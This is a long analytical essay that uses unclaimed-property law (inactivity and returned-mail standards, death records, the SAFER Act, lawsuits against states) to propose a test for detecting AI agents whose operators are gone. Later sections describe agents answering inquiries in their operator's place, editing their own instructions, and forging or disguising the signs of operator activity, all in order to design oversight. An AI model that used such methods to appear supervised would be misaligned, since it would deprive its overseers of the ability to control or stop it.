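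Figures on returned property don't show whether a state has resisted this temptation. The Florida Chief Financial Officer's *Chief Financial Officer Blaise Ingoglia Continues to Break Records with $92 Million* (2026) reports that Florida returned a record $92 million in March, after $88 million the month before. It doesn't connect the record with the 2024 rule. But in general, a state that takes accounts from people who are easy to find can return a lot of money, and its programme will look more successful than one that left those accounts alone.

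Fund companies have the opposite incentive. Like a broker managing a silent client's portfolio, they earn fees for as long as they keep an account, and a returned-mail standard lets them keep more accounts. A hosting company that charges an AI agent's operator every month is in a similar position because it can keep collecting the fee without knowing whether anyone still directs the agent.

Neither incentive proves that either side is arguing in bad faith, and states don't always choose the rule that brings in the most money. Florida narrowed its rule after two years. In 2026, Mississippi rejected a move to an inactivity standard, according to *Retirement nest eggs are in jeopardy. SAFER Act is the answer*, an opinion article by Gleason, an official at Americans for Tax Reform.

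### Death records

Silence and returned mail are indirect evidence that an owner has gone, whereas a death record is direct evidence. The holder compares its customer records with a database of reported deaths and, if it finds a match, tries to confirm that the dead person is its customer.

Life insurers in some states already search for deaths. The title of Florida's statute on unclaimed life insurance refers to the Death Master File, the Social Security Administration's list of reported deaths. The 2016 Uniform Act's section on retirement accounts does not require holders to search for deaths, but in certain cases a holder that comes across an indication that an owner has died has 90 days to try to confirm it.

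Checking owners against death records has a considerable advantage over both standards. A living owner doesn't have to do anything to avoid a match, so a patient investor is safe unless the database confuses her with someone else. Matching can also find owners whose deaths are recorded but whose accounts still look active because of standing instructions, representatives or software.

A database of deaths can't find living owners who have forgotten their accounts. Suppose that 300 of the 500 absent owners in the invented figures are dead. A perfect database would find all 300 without listing any present owner as dead, but it would miss the other 200.

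The result also depends on the legal effect of a match. Under the Uniform Act's rule for retirement accounts, a confirmed death can make the dormancy period start earlier for an owner who dies young, but the period still can't start until mail to the owner is returned undelivered. Read literally, this means a dead woman's retirement account would never be presumed abandoned while her widower kept accepting her mail, even if the holder had her death certificate.

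### The SAFER Act

A bill in Congress would make death the main test for investments. Representatives Sam Liccardo and Mike Lawler introduced H.R. 8338, the SAFER Act, the day after Warren sent her letter. Criscuolo and Kashawlic describe the bill as supporting longer dormancy periods and stronger notice. The sponsors say it would bar any transfer until the financial institution had confirmed the owner's death (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *New Bipartisan Bill Stops Government-Sanctioned Theft*, 2026).

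The bill's text supports the sponsors. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Safeguarding Americans' Fairly Earned Retirement Act of 2026* (2026), an institution could not hand over an individual's securities, digital assets or investment account until three years after it received confirmation of the death, and then only if nobody administering the estate had expressed interest during those years. If the account had another individual owner, the institution would need confirmation of that person's death too. It could confirm a death with a death certificate or other legal documents that it considered sufficient. The bill sets no dormancy period for living individuals, because their silence could never lead to a transfer.

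The bill would also require the institution to check a government death database after five years without contact with an owner who has reached retirement age, and every five years after that. *Federal Action on Unclaimed Property* (Pepper, 2026) gives the current retirement age as 73.

An owner who dies at 60 never reaches retirement age, so on a literal reading of the SAFER Act, the institution would never have to check whether she was dead. The Uniform Act avoids this problem in its life insurance rule by referring to the age the insured person "would have attained if living". Without similar words, the SAFER Act could leave a younger owner's investments with the institution indefinitely unless someone reported her death.

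The dates below show how the rules would treat one account, assuming each rule had applied throughout. A 74-year-old woman last logs in on 1 September 2020, and her mail keeps arriving. In one version, she is alive and content. In the other, she dies on 1 March 2022, her husband takes in the mail, and her broker learns of her death only from a database check five years after the login. The broker obtains the death certificate on 1 October 2025.

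| Rule | If she is alive | If she died in March 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-year inactivity standard | Presumption on 1 September 2023 | Presumption on 1 September 2023 |
| Returned-mail standard | No presumption | No presumption |
| Florida's 2026 law, location known | Presumption on 1 September 2030 | Presumption dated 1 March 2024, once the broker has evidence of the death |
| SAFER Act | No transfer | Transfer on 1 October 2028 at the earliest |

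Florida's law and the SAFER Act each treat the two versions differently because both use evidence of death. Florida would act on that evidence much sooner, but it would also presume the living woman had abandoned her account if she gave no sign for ten years.

ICI supports the SAFER Act, although it argued for a returned-mail standard in California. ICI's *Protecting Investors from Premature Account Seizures* says that the law should test whether an investor is truly lost, but the SAFER Act uses a different test. If a living investor moved abroad, forgot her fund and left no forwarding address, a returned-mail standard would eventually put the fund in a state's search engine. The SAFER Act would leave it with the fund company until the company learned that she had died.

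The bill was still at an early stage in the House Committee on Financial Services in May 2026, according to EY (2026). It would not cover ordinary bank deposits. It also would not require proof of death when the owner is a company or other organisation, so an institution could transfer an organisation's property after five years with no record of contact with a representative. A test for the many AI agents operated by companies would have to rely on similar evidence or on public records of dissolution, though a company that still exists may have forgotten its agent.

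Death records also depend on somebody discovering the death. If Pia Farrenkopf's bank had checked a death database in February 2012, three years after her last withdrawal, it would have found no record of her death, because nobody had yet found her body. But a three-year inactivity standard that didn't count her automatic payments as activity would have required the bank to try to contact her.

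## Notice, custody and return

When property is presumed abandoned, the holder must usually write to the owner before transferring it to the state, and transfers it only if she gives no sign of interest. After the transfer, the state must also try to notify her, and she can claim the property back. A mistaken presumption can therefore be corrected at several points, though the owner may still lose something.

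### From the first email to the transfer

For shares, the 2016 Uniform Act requires an inquiry before the dormancy period starts. If a broker sends an investor no paper mail, section 208(b) requires it to send the same email and follow-up letter as for retirement accounts.

After property is presumed abandoned, the holder must make another inquiry. Under section 501, it must write to the owner between 180 and 60 days before it files its report to the state. It must also email her if she has agreed to electronic delivery. The letter must describe the property, warn her that the state may sell anything other than money, and explain how to stop the transfer.

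The letter also gives her a deadline 30 days after its date, which is earlier than necessary. If a bank writes on 1 July and reports on 30 October, a reply in September would still restart the dormancy period under the reading of section 210 set out earlier.

A holder must generally hand over the property when it files the report, which must state that the holder sent the required notices. Holders also have their own reason to send them, because the Uniform Law Commission made their protection from later claims depend on substantially complying with the notice rules.

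Section 501 does not require a letter if the property is worth less than $50 or if the holder's records show that the address is invalid. The second exception matters most for shares under a returned-mail standard, because the returned letters that led to the presumption of abandonment also excuse the holder from sending the final notice. According to the official comment, the holder no longer has to make any other effort to find the owner. The notice therefore works better for an investor who has left the shares alone but is still at a known address than for one who has moved.

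The state has better means than a broker of finding the second investor. The administrator must write to owners of property worth $50 or more, or email them if it has no valid postal address. It must also advertise in newspapers and maintain a searchable website. Section 504 lets it ask other state agencies for an owner's current address, which a broker can't do.

The dates below follow one investor's shares through the uniform text, assuming that she never responds.

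| Step | Time limit | Date |
|---|---|---|
| She logs in for the last time | | 1 February 2022 |
| The broker emails her | Within two years | 1 February 2024 |
| The broker writes by first-class mail | Promptly after 30 days without an answer | 4 March 2024 |
| The post office returns the letter | | 25 March 2024 |
| The presumption arises | Three years after the return | 25 March 2027 |
| The broker reports and transfers the shares | Before 1 November | 29 October 2027 |
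| The state notifies her | | 15 November 2027 |
| The state may sell | Three years after receipt and notice | 15 November 2030 |
| Her right to replacement shares or market value ends | Six years after delivery | 29 October 2033 |

### Why a reply is strong evidence

California requires an earlier notice, generally 6 to 12 months before the property becomes reportable, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill on returned mail, *AB 2031 (Petrie-Norris)* (2026). The holder must enclose a form for the owner to indicate that she is still active, and the dormancy period restarts if she signs and returns it. The holder may instead let her respond by telephone or electronically.

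A signed form sent in reply to a notice letter is much better evidence of an active owner than a monthly transfer, because somebody had to read the letter and decide to answer it. The reply is also recent and concerns the specific property, so it shows that the owner knows about that property.

In the invented figures used earlier, an inactivity standard catches 3,800 accounts with present owners and 495 with absent ones after three years, so the odds that an owner is present are nearly 8 to 1. Suppose that 70% of the present owners answer a letter, and that somebody else answers for 2% of the absent ones. A reply then raises the odds to about 270 to 1, and silence lowers them to about 2.3 to 1.

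On these assumptions, the letters prevent mistaken transfers for 2,660 present owners. Another 1,140 present owners don't reply, and they still hold seven in ten of the accounts that go to the state. Failure to answer a letter is stronger evidence of absence than ordinary silence, but it is far from proof.

The reply rate also affects which standard is better. Without letters, the inactivity standard was better only if missing an absent owner was more than about 12 times as harmful as wrongly presuming abandonment. With these letters, and assuming no owner whose mail is returned replies, that ratio falls to between three and four. If only 30 in 100 present owners reply, it is about nine.

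There seems to be no official figure for how many owners answer holders' notices, so it is hard to know how much of the problem with inactivity standards these notices solve.

A reply is also weaker evidence of the owner's activity if someone else could have sent it. A relative might sign the form, or an AI agent might answer the email, so a holder that wants to hear from the owner has to check who replied.

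### How much property owners recover

States more readily publish how much property they return than how many owners respond to notices. State of Delaware News' *Unclaimed Property MONEY MATCH Program Returns over $1.2 million to Delaware Taxpayers* (2026) describes an annual programme that sends checks to residents. Delaware has recently collected more than $400 million a year in unclaimed property, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), so the programme returned about 0.3% of a year's collections. But the state also returns property in other ways, and many owners presumably live elsewhere, because Delaware is the legal home of more than a million companies.

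In 2024, states nationwide returned an amount equal to about 6% of what they had held the year before. An owner who knows what to claim has a chance of recovering her property that is much higher than 6%.

Under the 2016 Uniform Act, the administrator must decide a claim within 90 days and pay within 30 days of allowing it. If the administrator misses the deadline for a decision, the claim counts as denied and the owner can go to court. California allows 180 days for a decision but sets no time limit for making a claim. An owner may also get her money from her old bank, because the bank can recover what it pays her from the state.

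### Cash, keepsakes and shares

Cash is the easiest property to restore. The owner of a $10,000 savings account can get $10,000 back, although she may lose the interest. Under the Uniform Act, the state pays interest on such deposits for up to ten years, at the account's old rate or a legal rate, whichever is lower. California keeps the income that accrues after the transfer to the state. Delaware also denies owners the interest earned while the state has their property, a rule that John Light challenged in federal district court in Delaware. An owner denied interest on the $10,000 account would lose $2,000 over five years at 4% simple interest.

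The contents of a safe-deposit box may be irreplaceable. The Uniform Act lets the administrator destroy property with no substantial commercial value. Its comment gives personal correspondence as an example, but adds that the administrator should consider what the letters might mean to the owner. The Act also bars the administrator from selling military medals.

Shares are harder to restore than cash because their price may rise after the state sells them. The buyer takes them free of the owner's claim, so even an owner who proves the transfer was a mistake can't get them back from the buyer.

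The Uniform Act puts much of this risk on the state. The administrator must keep shares for at least three years after receiving them and notifying the owner. If the administrator then sells them and the owner claims within six years of delivery, she gets replacement shares or their market value at the time of the claim. After six years, she gets only the sale proceeds and any income from before the sale. The drafters note that this gives the administrator a reason to wait longer than three years before selling.

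California requires its Controller to sell listed shares and gives the owner only the net proceeds, no matter how soon she claims. Suppose the state receives 100 shares at $50 and the owner claims them four years later, when they are worth $90 each. If California sold them on arrival, she gets $5,000, whereas under the Uniform Act she gets the shares or $9,000. According to the California analysis, the sale can also leave her with an unexpected tax bill.

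The National Law Review describes a case in which Delaware sold shares three days after receiving them. Two scientists had created a drug for Idenix, a pharmaceutical company, and two Belgian companies held their shares. The scientists still worked for Idenix, and no mail to the shareholders had come back, but Idenix's transfer agent delivered the shares to Delaware on 2 January 2009. One telephone call to the scientists could probably have prevented the transfer. The state sold the shares on 5 January for about $1.7 million, or roughly $3.03 each, and could no longer return the originals.

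Cryptocurrency raises the same problem, because a state that sells the coins can return only money. The Uniform Act's six-year protection covers only securities. If a coin isn't a security, the general rule lets the administrator sell it after three years, and an owner who claims it a year later gets only the sale proceeds, however much the price has risen since.

### Two lawsuits over what the state owes

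Two federal lawsuits concern what a state must do when its procedure fails. Jaime Vial is suing Delaware on behalf of the estate of Rene Correa Borquez, the Chilean investor whose case Senator Warren cited. According to the Delaware federal district court's order in *Vial v. Mayrack* (2026), the state eventually paid about $2.6 million, and Vial wants another $11 million for the value he says the estate lost.

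On 23 March 2026, Judge Maryellen Noreika refused to dismiss the case. At that stage she had to assume that Vial's factual allegations were true, so she did not decide whether Delaware had failed to notify anyone or owed more money.

Vial has also begun buying shares he intends to leave untouched, expecting Delaware to take them after three years. The judge accepted this as a plausible threat of future injury. If Delaware took them, it would be presuming that Vial had abandoned shares he was already suing the state about.

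Other judges have been less persuaded by fears of a second seizure. Two months earlier, a federal judge in New Jersey dismissed a similar suit by a Chilean citizen for lack of standing, according to *NJ Court Won't Probe State's Unclaimed Property Law* (Dixon, 2026). Judge Noreika had also dismissed an earlier takings claim over shares that Delaware had allegedly sold. Alston & Bird (2026) attributes the different result to Vial's detailed account of the shares and their value.

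Even if Vial proves his case, he may not be able to collect. The Eleventh Amendment generally prevents federal courts from ordering a state to pay damages from its treasury. Vial wants to be paid from a reserve that Delaware keeps for extraordinary claims, and that reserve may be outside the amendment's protection. The judge found the reserve's operation "decidedly unclear" and ordered the parties to exchange evidence about it quickly. Spotlight Delaware reported in June that the state has meanwhile allocated some of the reserve to port construction.

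The other lawsuit, against Colorado, involves much smaller sums. David Knellinger and Robert Storey found their names on the state's unclaimed property website. Colorado Lawyer's *Knellinger v. Young* reports that the site listed Knellinger's property at between $50 and $249 and Storey's at under $50. Both say they received no notice, and neither filed a claim with the state before suing. Storey's property would have been too small to require a letter under the Uniform Act's suggested threshold.

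In 2025, the federal appeals court for the region ruled that the men could sue without filing a claim first. It held that moving private money into state ownership for state use would be a taking, for which the Constitution requires compensation. But on 13 February, in *Knellinger v. Young* (2026), Judge Charlotte Sweeney of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed the takings claims because the officials were immune from them. She let the men continue with their claim that officials had failed to give the notice that Colorado law required. In August she authorised an immediate appeal of the dismissal, according to *Federal judge green-lights immediate appeal in challenge to Colorado's unclaimed property program* (Karlik, 2026).

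Judge Sweeney's decision also suggests that the Constitution may require very little notice. She relied partly on a 1944 case in which the Supreme Court accepted as notice a list of abandoned deposits posted at the courthouse, together with the statute and the state's taking possession. She compared that list to Colorado's website. Some justices have had doubts about such notice. Reed Smith's *Update on Delaware unclaimed property law in Vial v. Mayrack* quotes a 2016 opinion in which Justice Alito, joined by Justice Thomas, wrote that owners were becoming easier to find while many states appeared to be doing less to notify them.

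Federal appeals courts disagree about whether custody can be a taking. Alston & Bird's *What's UP with Recent Unclaimed Property Litigation?* (2026) explains that the court covering California says it can't, because the state holds the property in trust for the owner. That court allows owners to seek the return of property the state still has, but it won't order compensation for gains after a sale, so an owner's legal position there can depend on whether she sues before or after the state sells her shares.

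### When frequent mistakes are tolerable

A test can afford to be wrong often if an inquiry comes before its result takes effect and if someone can undo that result later. The lasting harm depends on all three parts:

*lasting harm* = *mistaken presumptions* × *share that the inquiry fails to correct* × *loss per owner that nobody can restore*

In the invented figures, an inactivity standard produces 3,800 mistaken presumptions, and the letters fail to correct 30% of them. If the accounts contain cash and the state repays it with interest, the remaining 1,140 owners suffer mainly delay and paperwork. If each account contains the 100 shares in the California example, and each owner claims after four years, together they lose $4.56 million. The same test and letters therefore lead to very different harm, depending on what the accounts contain. Mistakenly pausing an AI agent would likewise do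 less harm than mistakenly deleting it, so a pause would take much less evidence to justify.

The inquiry and the later remedy are less independent than the formula makes them look, because both can fail for the same reason. An investor who has moved without telling her broker will probably miss the letter, and she is also likely to discover the transfer late, perhaps after the six years in which the Uniform Act would have given her the shares' current value.

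## An owner-activity test written for AI agents

No published work appears to have applied unclaimed property law's test of owner activity to AI agents. The test below was therefore built from the legal materials, and no legislature, court or company is known to use it.

### The nearest proposals

Hu and Fangting borrow the idea of escheat, but their procedure usually starts with proof that the operator has died. Their fictional standard builds on a real draft, ERC-7878, which lets the owner of a digital token record a will and appoint executors. An heir receives the token only after a public announcement of the death and a waiting period.

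*Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) gives silence a larger role in a speculative design for an agent that starts work when a person dies and carries out that person's will. Anyone who posts a bond may claim that the person has died. Missed check-ins count as evidence, and they count for more the longer the silence lasts. The claim can then be challenged for a set period, which is shorter when the evidence is stronger. Any authenticated sign of life from the person defeats the claim, much as one reply defeats a presumption of abandonment.

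Regular check-ins are a chore, though, and living people will sometimes forget them. Unclaimed property law also counts things owners do for their own reasons, such as looking at a balance.

Other writers focus more on what to do about abandoned AI than on how to recognise it. Fagan compares hard-to-trace AI to a captured wild animal that escapes. If the animal stays at large too long, the law treats it as wild again and its owner loses it. That rule also depends on time, but the time runs from the escape, and an agent that has lost its operator may not have moved at all. *Python Hunting*, by Stone and Stone, compares abandoned robots to the pet pythons that people released into the Everglades. Its proposals include licences, kill switches, bounties and a tag for each machine. A tag would help here because a hosting company could use it to find out whom to ask.

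A simpler engineering remedy is to give agents a limited lifespan, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends, so that they shut down automatically if nobody is left to stop them. This works well for an agent that should exist for an hour. If an agent is meant to run for years, its operator has to keep renewing it, and if the operator forgets, the agent stops even though somebody still wants it.

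### The test

The *host* applies the test. It is the company or department that runs the platform on which an agent works and can stop the agent there, so its position resembles a holder's. The test is:

> The host presumes that an agent has no operator when no operator has initiated a verifiable act for a set period and a direct inquiry has gone unanswered.

An *operator-initiated act* is an event that would not have happened without a new decision by the operator. If an operator changes an agent's weekly task, the change is an operator-initiated act, but the agent's later performances of the task are not, because the test uses the single-act reading of standing instructions.

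The test produces two dates:

*inquiry date* = *last verified operator-initiated act* + *set period*

*presumption date* = *inquiry date* + *time allowed for an answer*

Any verified act by the operator before the presumption date starts the set period again. An act after that date rebuts the presumption.

This test puts the inquiry first, whereas under most of the statutes silence alone creates the presumption of abandonment and the holder writes to the owner afterwards. South Dakota's statute comes close to this order. As published by CounselStack, it requires a holder, before filing its annual report, to contact the owner and take the steps needed "to prevent abandonment from being presumed".

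The test should include the inquiry because silence is weak evidence. Investigators interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect uncontrolled AI from public information, face a similar problem. They look for accounts that lack an ordinary person's digital traces, but they treat this only as a reason to look closer, since it can't confirm anything by itself.

Even both conditions together do not prove that an agent has no operator. In the invented figures for bank customers, the odds were still about 2.3 to 1 that the owner was present after a period of silence and then an unanswered letter. Operators of agents may be easier or harder to reach than bank customers, and nobody seems to have measured the difference. The presumption should therefore justify only a pause that the host can reverse.

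The test treats acts by representatives differently than the 2016 Uniform Act does. The Act presumes that a representative acts for the owner, but a representative's act is poor evidence that the owner is alive. For an AI agent, what matters is whether anyone who knows about it directs it or would take responsibility for it. A human assistant with authority over the agent can be that person, so the assistant's acts count. Acts by another AI agent do not count, even if the operator once put that agent in charge.

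### Which events count

The table classifies the events a host is most likely to find in its records. A *second factor* is proof of identity required in addition to a password, such as a code from a phone. *Key rotation* means replacing the secret keys a program uses to reach other systems.

| Event | Legal counterpart | Operator-initiated? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled run | Monthly transfer under a standing instruction | No |
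| Automatic card charge | Automatic bill payment from the owner's account | No |
| The agent's own tool calls and messages | Trades by a broker who manages a silent client's portfolio | No |
| Scripted key rotation | A bank's move to new computer software | No |
| Human login with a second factor | Balance inquiry by an owner who proves her identity at the time | Yes |
| Edited instruction | Owner's instruction to change what the account contains | Doubtful |
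| New payment method | Owner's setting up of a new payment plan | Doubtful |
| Reply to an inquiry | Signed form that the owner returns after a notice | Yes, if the host can verify the sender |

Scheduled runs, card charges, tool calls and scripted key rotation could all continue after the operator died. California might well count some of them, since it accepts automatic transfers that the owner authorised, but this test follows Iowa in requiring acts that the owner initiates. Delaware's rule on self-renewing deposits is another model for scheduled runs. In CounselStack's published version, the dormancy period starts at the deposit's maturity or the last sign from the owner, whichever is earlier, so later renewals can't postpone it.

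An agent's own work is the most visible item in the log, but also the most misleading evidence of operator activity. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that begins an unsupervised session when its user has been away for more than 30 minutes. Without further instruction, it chooses tasks such as inspecting files and building tools, under a policy that rules out payments and publication. A host that counted this work as operator activity would treat the user as present, even though the agent began the work because the user was away.

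The timing of an event doesn't prove who caused it either. One practitioner quoted in *Signals in the Noise* pointed out that people could tell future agents to post only in office hours and to simulate lunch breaks and holidays. The study's clearest example of machine-like timing is an agent that was active on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break, but an operator could easily hide that pattern.

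A login with a second factor is better evidence. Microsoft notes that agents usually don't present one when they sign in. The evidence weakens if the agent can read the codes, for example in the operator's email, or can use a session that the operator has left open. Tying the session to one device doesn't solve the open-session problem. Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* explains that this protection can't distinguish the user from an agent that runs as the user on the same machine. The host should therefore record when the person supplied the second factor and ignore later activity in the session.

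An edit to an agent's instructions is doubtful evidence of owner activity because the agent may have made it. The agents that Shapira and colleagues studied could change any file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions. The host should count an edit only if the log connects it to a human login with a second factor.

A person usually adds a new payment method, but may never have heard of the agent. Suppose a company's card expires and a clerk enters the new number for the whole cloud account. The new card can pay the agent's bills for several years, even though the clerk doesn't know the agent exists. The bank customer whose new address was applied to a savings account she didn't know about was in the same position. The host should count a new card only if the person added it specifically for that agent.

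A reply to an inquiry is the strongest sign in the table if a person sent it, for the same reasons that a reply to a holder's notice is strong. Shapira and colleagues' agents had their own email accounts, answered routine messages themselves and passed only unusual ones to their operators. An agent with access to its operator's inbox might treat "Do you still want this service?" as routine. The inquiry should therefore ask the operator to log in with a second factor and answer there.

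The table omits requests from people who can use an agent but can't change or stop it, though many agents receive them. These requests don't count as operator-initiated acts, just as a purchase with a gift card shows that somebody is using the card but not that the original buyer remembers it. They do identify other people the host can ask.

### From event log to pause

The procedure below uses a period of 180 days and allows 30 days for an answer. Both numbers are only illustrations.

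1. The host records who operates each agent, a second contact, and the date of the last verified operator-initiated act. It keeps that date separate from the date of the agent's last run.
2. Software checks the event log every day and moves the date forward when it finds an act that counts. A person looks at the doubtful events if they would change the result.
3. When 180 days have passed without such an act, the host sends the operator an inquiry. The agent keeps running.
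4. If nobody has answered after 15 days, the host tries another channel. It also writes to the second contact and to anyone who has used the agent recently.
5. If nobody has answered after 30 days, the host presumes that the agent is operator-less. It saves the agent's state and pauses it.
6. The host keeps the saved state and restarts the agent if a verified operator asks. Deletion requires a separate decision and better evidence.

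The inquiry should describe what the agent does, when it started, what it costs and which systems it can reach, so that someone who has forgotten the agent can recognise it. It should offer the choice of keeping the agent, handing it to someone else or stopping it. As under Iowa's rule, a message such as "I've finished with this" is not a reason to leave the agent as it is.

Saving an agent's state means keeping whatever it would need to carry on. For the agents that Shapira and colleagues set up, that would include the files holding their instructions, identity, user details, long-term memory and daily logs, which were all stored on a 20-gigabyte volume. The host would also have to save the schedule and a list of unfinished jobs. It usually can't save the underlying model, which the provider might retire during a long pause, so the restarted agent could behave differently.

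To pause the agent, the host stops its schedule and suspends its access to other systems. Any helper agents it has started need to stop too. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends designing a coordinating agent to signal its helpers when it shuts down, so that they shut down too. It also suggests capping how many helpers can run at once, to limit the damage if some miss the signal.

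A pause also needs someone who can end it. In Entra, Microsoft's system for managing identities, a *sponsor* is the person accountable for an agent. Entra Diff (2026), which tracks changes in Microsoft's documentation, reports that sponsors can disable an agent's identity, but only an owner or administrator can restore it. Deleting an agent may be irreversible. In the Microsoft 365 admin centre, administrators can unblock an agent they have blocked, but deleting an agent permanently removes it and its files.

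Some agents are dangerous to pause. AWS's *Decommission unused agents and prevent agent sprawl* gives the example of disaster-recovery agents, which look idle most of the year but are essential when something goes wrong. A host that can't reach such an agent's operator should find somebody who depends on the agent before switching it off, even if that takes longer than 30 days.

### Five agents

All five agents below are invented, as are their operators.

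A sales manager sets up an agent on 12 January 2026 to email her a report every Monday. She reads each report and is happy with it, so she doesn't log in again until the host sends her an inquiry on 11 July. She logs in and answers on 14 July, which takes a few minutes and postpones the next inquiry to 10 January 2027.

If she misses both messages, the host pauses the agent on 10 August. She notices when the report due on 17 August doesn't arrive, and the host restarts the agent from its saved state. Inactivity standards lead to the same mistake with patient investors, but she discovers this one within a week because she wants the reports. The host could avoid most such inquiries by putting the reports on a page that requires a second factor, because it would then have a record of her reading them. It can't see whether she opens an email.

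A retired engineer has an agent that trades shares through his brokerage account. He last logs in to the agent's platform on 3 February 2026 and dies on 20 February. The agent trades every weekday, and his card pays the monthly fee. Nothing in the trading record changes after his death. The host sends its inquiry on 2 August, tries to reach him through a second channel on 17 August, and pauses the agent on 1 September. By then the agent has traded for more than six months without an operator.

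When the host pauses the agent, it should stop new trades but leave in place any standing orders to sell shares if the price falls below a certain level, since cancelling them could lose the estate money. If the engineer's daughter sees the August message and replies that he has died, the host has no reason to wait until September. But her reply doesn't make her the operator. That role passes to whoever has a right to it, as a dead owner's property does in Illinois, and the executor of his estate can then decide whether to keep the agent.

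A software developer builds an agent that sorts invoices for her employer. She last changes it on 2 March 2026 and leaves the firm on 30 April, when the firm closes her account. Six people in the accounts department still use the agent every day, but none of them can alter it. Their requests don't count as operator-initiated acts, so the host, here the firm's own IT department, sends its inquiry on 29 August, and the message to the developer bounces.

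Because the developer's address has failed, the IT department writes directly to the second contact and the users. The head of accounts replies on 2 September that her department relies on the agent and that she will take charge of it. A host that wrote only to the recorded operator would get no answer and would pause an agent that six people need. The firm was the operator all along, since it could have stopped the agent at any time and people there knew about it, but nobody had the job of stopping it.

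When an agent pays its own bills, the host has less evidence of whether anyone still operates it. Suppose a student launches an agent on 10 November 2025 to sell market summaries for cryptocurrency. It pays for its server from its own wallet on the first of each month. The student last logs in on 5 January 2026, then starts a new job and forgets about the agent. Like automatic premium loans, the server payments need nothing from him, so they show only that the agent has customers. The host sends its inquiry on 4 July and pauses the agent on 3 August, two days after the agent paid for another month.

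The result would be the same for Hu and Fangting's satisfied operator if the agent's surplus reached him automatically every Friday and he ignored the inquiry. If he had to log in with a second factor to withdraw the money, each withdrawal would count as owner activity, so the host would never need to send the inquiry.

The procedure fails at the pause if no single company hosts the agent. Hu and Fangting describe agents on decentralised networks whose keys sit inside sealed hardware, so that even the person who deployed an agent can't extract its keys. Someone could still publish an inquiry and ask the operator to answer with a digital signature, provided that only the operator holds the signing key. But if nobody answered, there would be no host to pause the agent. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to the businesses that such agents deal with. For instance, companies that issue digital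 currencies could freeze the agents' funds, and websites could stop listing the agents.

A shop owner runs fifty agents that watch her competitors' prices. She logs in to the platform every weekday and often changes one or two of them, but she last opened agent 37's page on 16 March 2026. Under a rule like Delaware's for linked accounts, her daily logins would count as activity for all fifty agents, including any she had forgotten. The test counts only acts that concern the particular agent, so the host asks her about agent 37 on Saturday 12 September. She replies on Monday that the shop it watches closed in the spring, and she stops it.

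She might instead have replied that number 37 was doing what she wanted. The host can't tell in advance, but it knows she is easy to reach, so a mistaken pause is unlikely. The bigger risk is that she gets tired of being asked. If the host asked about each of her fifty agents separately every 180 days, it could send her about a hundred messages a year. It could instead send one list of all the agents that will soon reach 180 days, with a separate choice for each. A single button to keep them all would be quicker, but pressing it would hardly show that she remembered number 37.

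### The disabled-owner check

Companies now mostly start instead by checking whether the person recorded as the agent's owner still has an active account. Microsoft's *Admins can manage ownerless Copilot agents with new lifecycle controls* (2025) defines ownerless agents as those whose creators have left the organisation. Obsidian Security similarly defines an "orphaned" agent as one that keeps operating after its creator's or owner's account has been disabled or deleted. The catalogue page *AI Agents* describes a ready-made search for Microsoft's Sentinel security software that finds agents whose owners have disabled accounts or have been removed, and recommends assigning a new owner.

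This check is fast and takes little effort, because a firm already knows which accounts it has closed and the search needs no judgement about what an event in a log means. It also doesn't flag an agent just because its operator has been silent for a long time. The table shows how it would treat the five agents.

| Agent | Does it have an operator? | Owner-activity test | Disabled-owner check |
|---|---|---|---|
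| Report-writer | Yes | Inquiry on 11 July 2026; she replies | No alert |
| Trading agent | No, he has died | Inquiry on 2 August; pause on 1 September | No alert |
| Invoice agent | Yes, the firm | Inquiry on 29 August; head of accounts takes over | Alert on 30 April |
| Self-paying agent | No, he has forgotten it | Inquiry on 4 July; pause on 3 August | No alert |
| Price monitor number 37 | Unclear until she replies | Inquiry on 12 September; she stops it | No alert |

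The check catches one of the five, the invoice agent, and misses both agents that clearly have no operator. This result depends partly on the examples, because the engineer and the student were private customers and no employer had a reason to close their accounts. If the engineer had run his agent at work, his firm would probably have disabled his account soon after he died, and the check would have found the agent months before the owner-activity test did.

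Inside a firm, an automatic change of sponsor can hide the problem. When a sponsor leaves, Entra reassigns the sponsorship to that person's manager, according to Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization*. Microsoft offers tasks that email the manager and any co-sponsors about the change, but a firm has to set them up. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that without such workflows, a departing sponsor's agents "silently transfer". If the developer had been the invoice agent's sponsor, her manager might have become responsible for it on 30 April without knowing it existed. A check for disabled sponsors would then find nothing wrong. The owner-activity test would still lead to an inquiry on 29 August, because the transfer is not an act by the manager.

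*Orphaned Agent Detection and Remediation*, part of a framework for financial firms that use Microsoft's tools, lists ten warning signs. Five of them concern a missing or disabled owner, sponsor or creator. The others include a deleted working environment, an expired licence and an agent missing from the firm's register. The framework gives a firm 7 to 30 days to act on an agent with no owner, with the shortest deadline for agents used across the whole enterprise.

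The framework also looks for inactivity, but by the agent rather than by its owner. It flags an agent that no person or program has called for 90 days. AWS similarly recommends tracking when each agent last ran and sending the idle ones to their owners for review. These checks are a sensible way to find waste, but they would probably flag none of the five agents above, because all five work regularly. A bank using the same rule would not have flagged Pia Farrenkopf's account until the money ran out.

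A host can combine the two approaches by sending the inquiry as soon as an account is disabled. Florida's rule for securities is similar in that it uses the earliest of several dates. With this change, the IT department would have written to the accounts department on 30 April, and the head of accounts could have taken charge of the invoice agent about four months sooner. The dates for the trading agent and the self-paying agent would stay the same, because both operators' accounts were still open.

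## Objections to the test and replies

The case for asking whether an AI agent still has an operator rests on three premises:

1. Operators leave signs that software running on old instructions does not.
2. Somebody is in a position to see those signs.
3. If no sign appears for long enough, the agent is likely enough to have no operator that an inquiry is worth the trouble.

These premises justify asking whether the agent has an operator, but not pausing it. Pausing the agent also requires assuming that an operator who exists will usually answer and that nothing else will. Banks can assume this fairly safely when they write to a customer about a savings account. The assumption is much less safe for an agent that can read its operator's email, because the agent could answer in the operator's place.

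### Forged signs

An automatic monthly transfer can lead a bank to believe that a dead customer is still active, but the money in the account cannot log in, change the address or reply to a letter. An AI agent with its operator's credentials can do all three, so the first premise may be true of bank accounts but false of agents.

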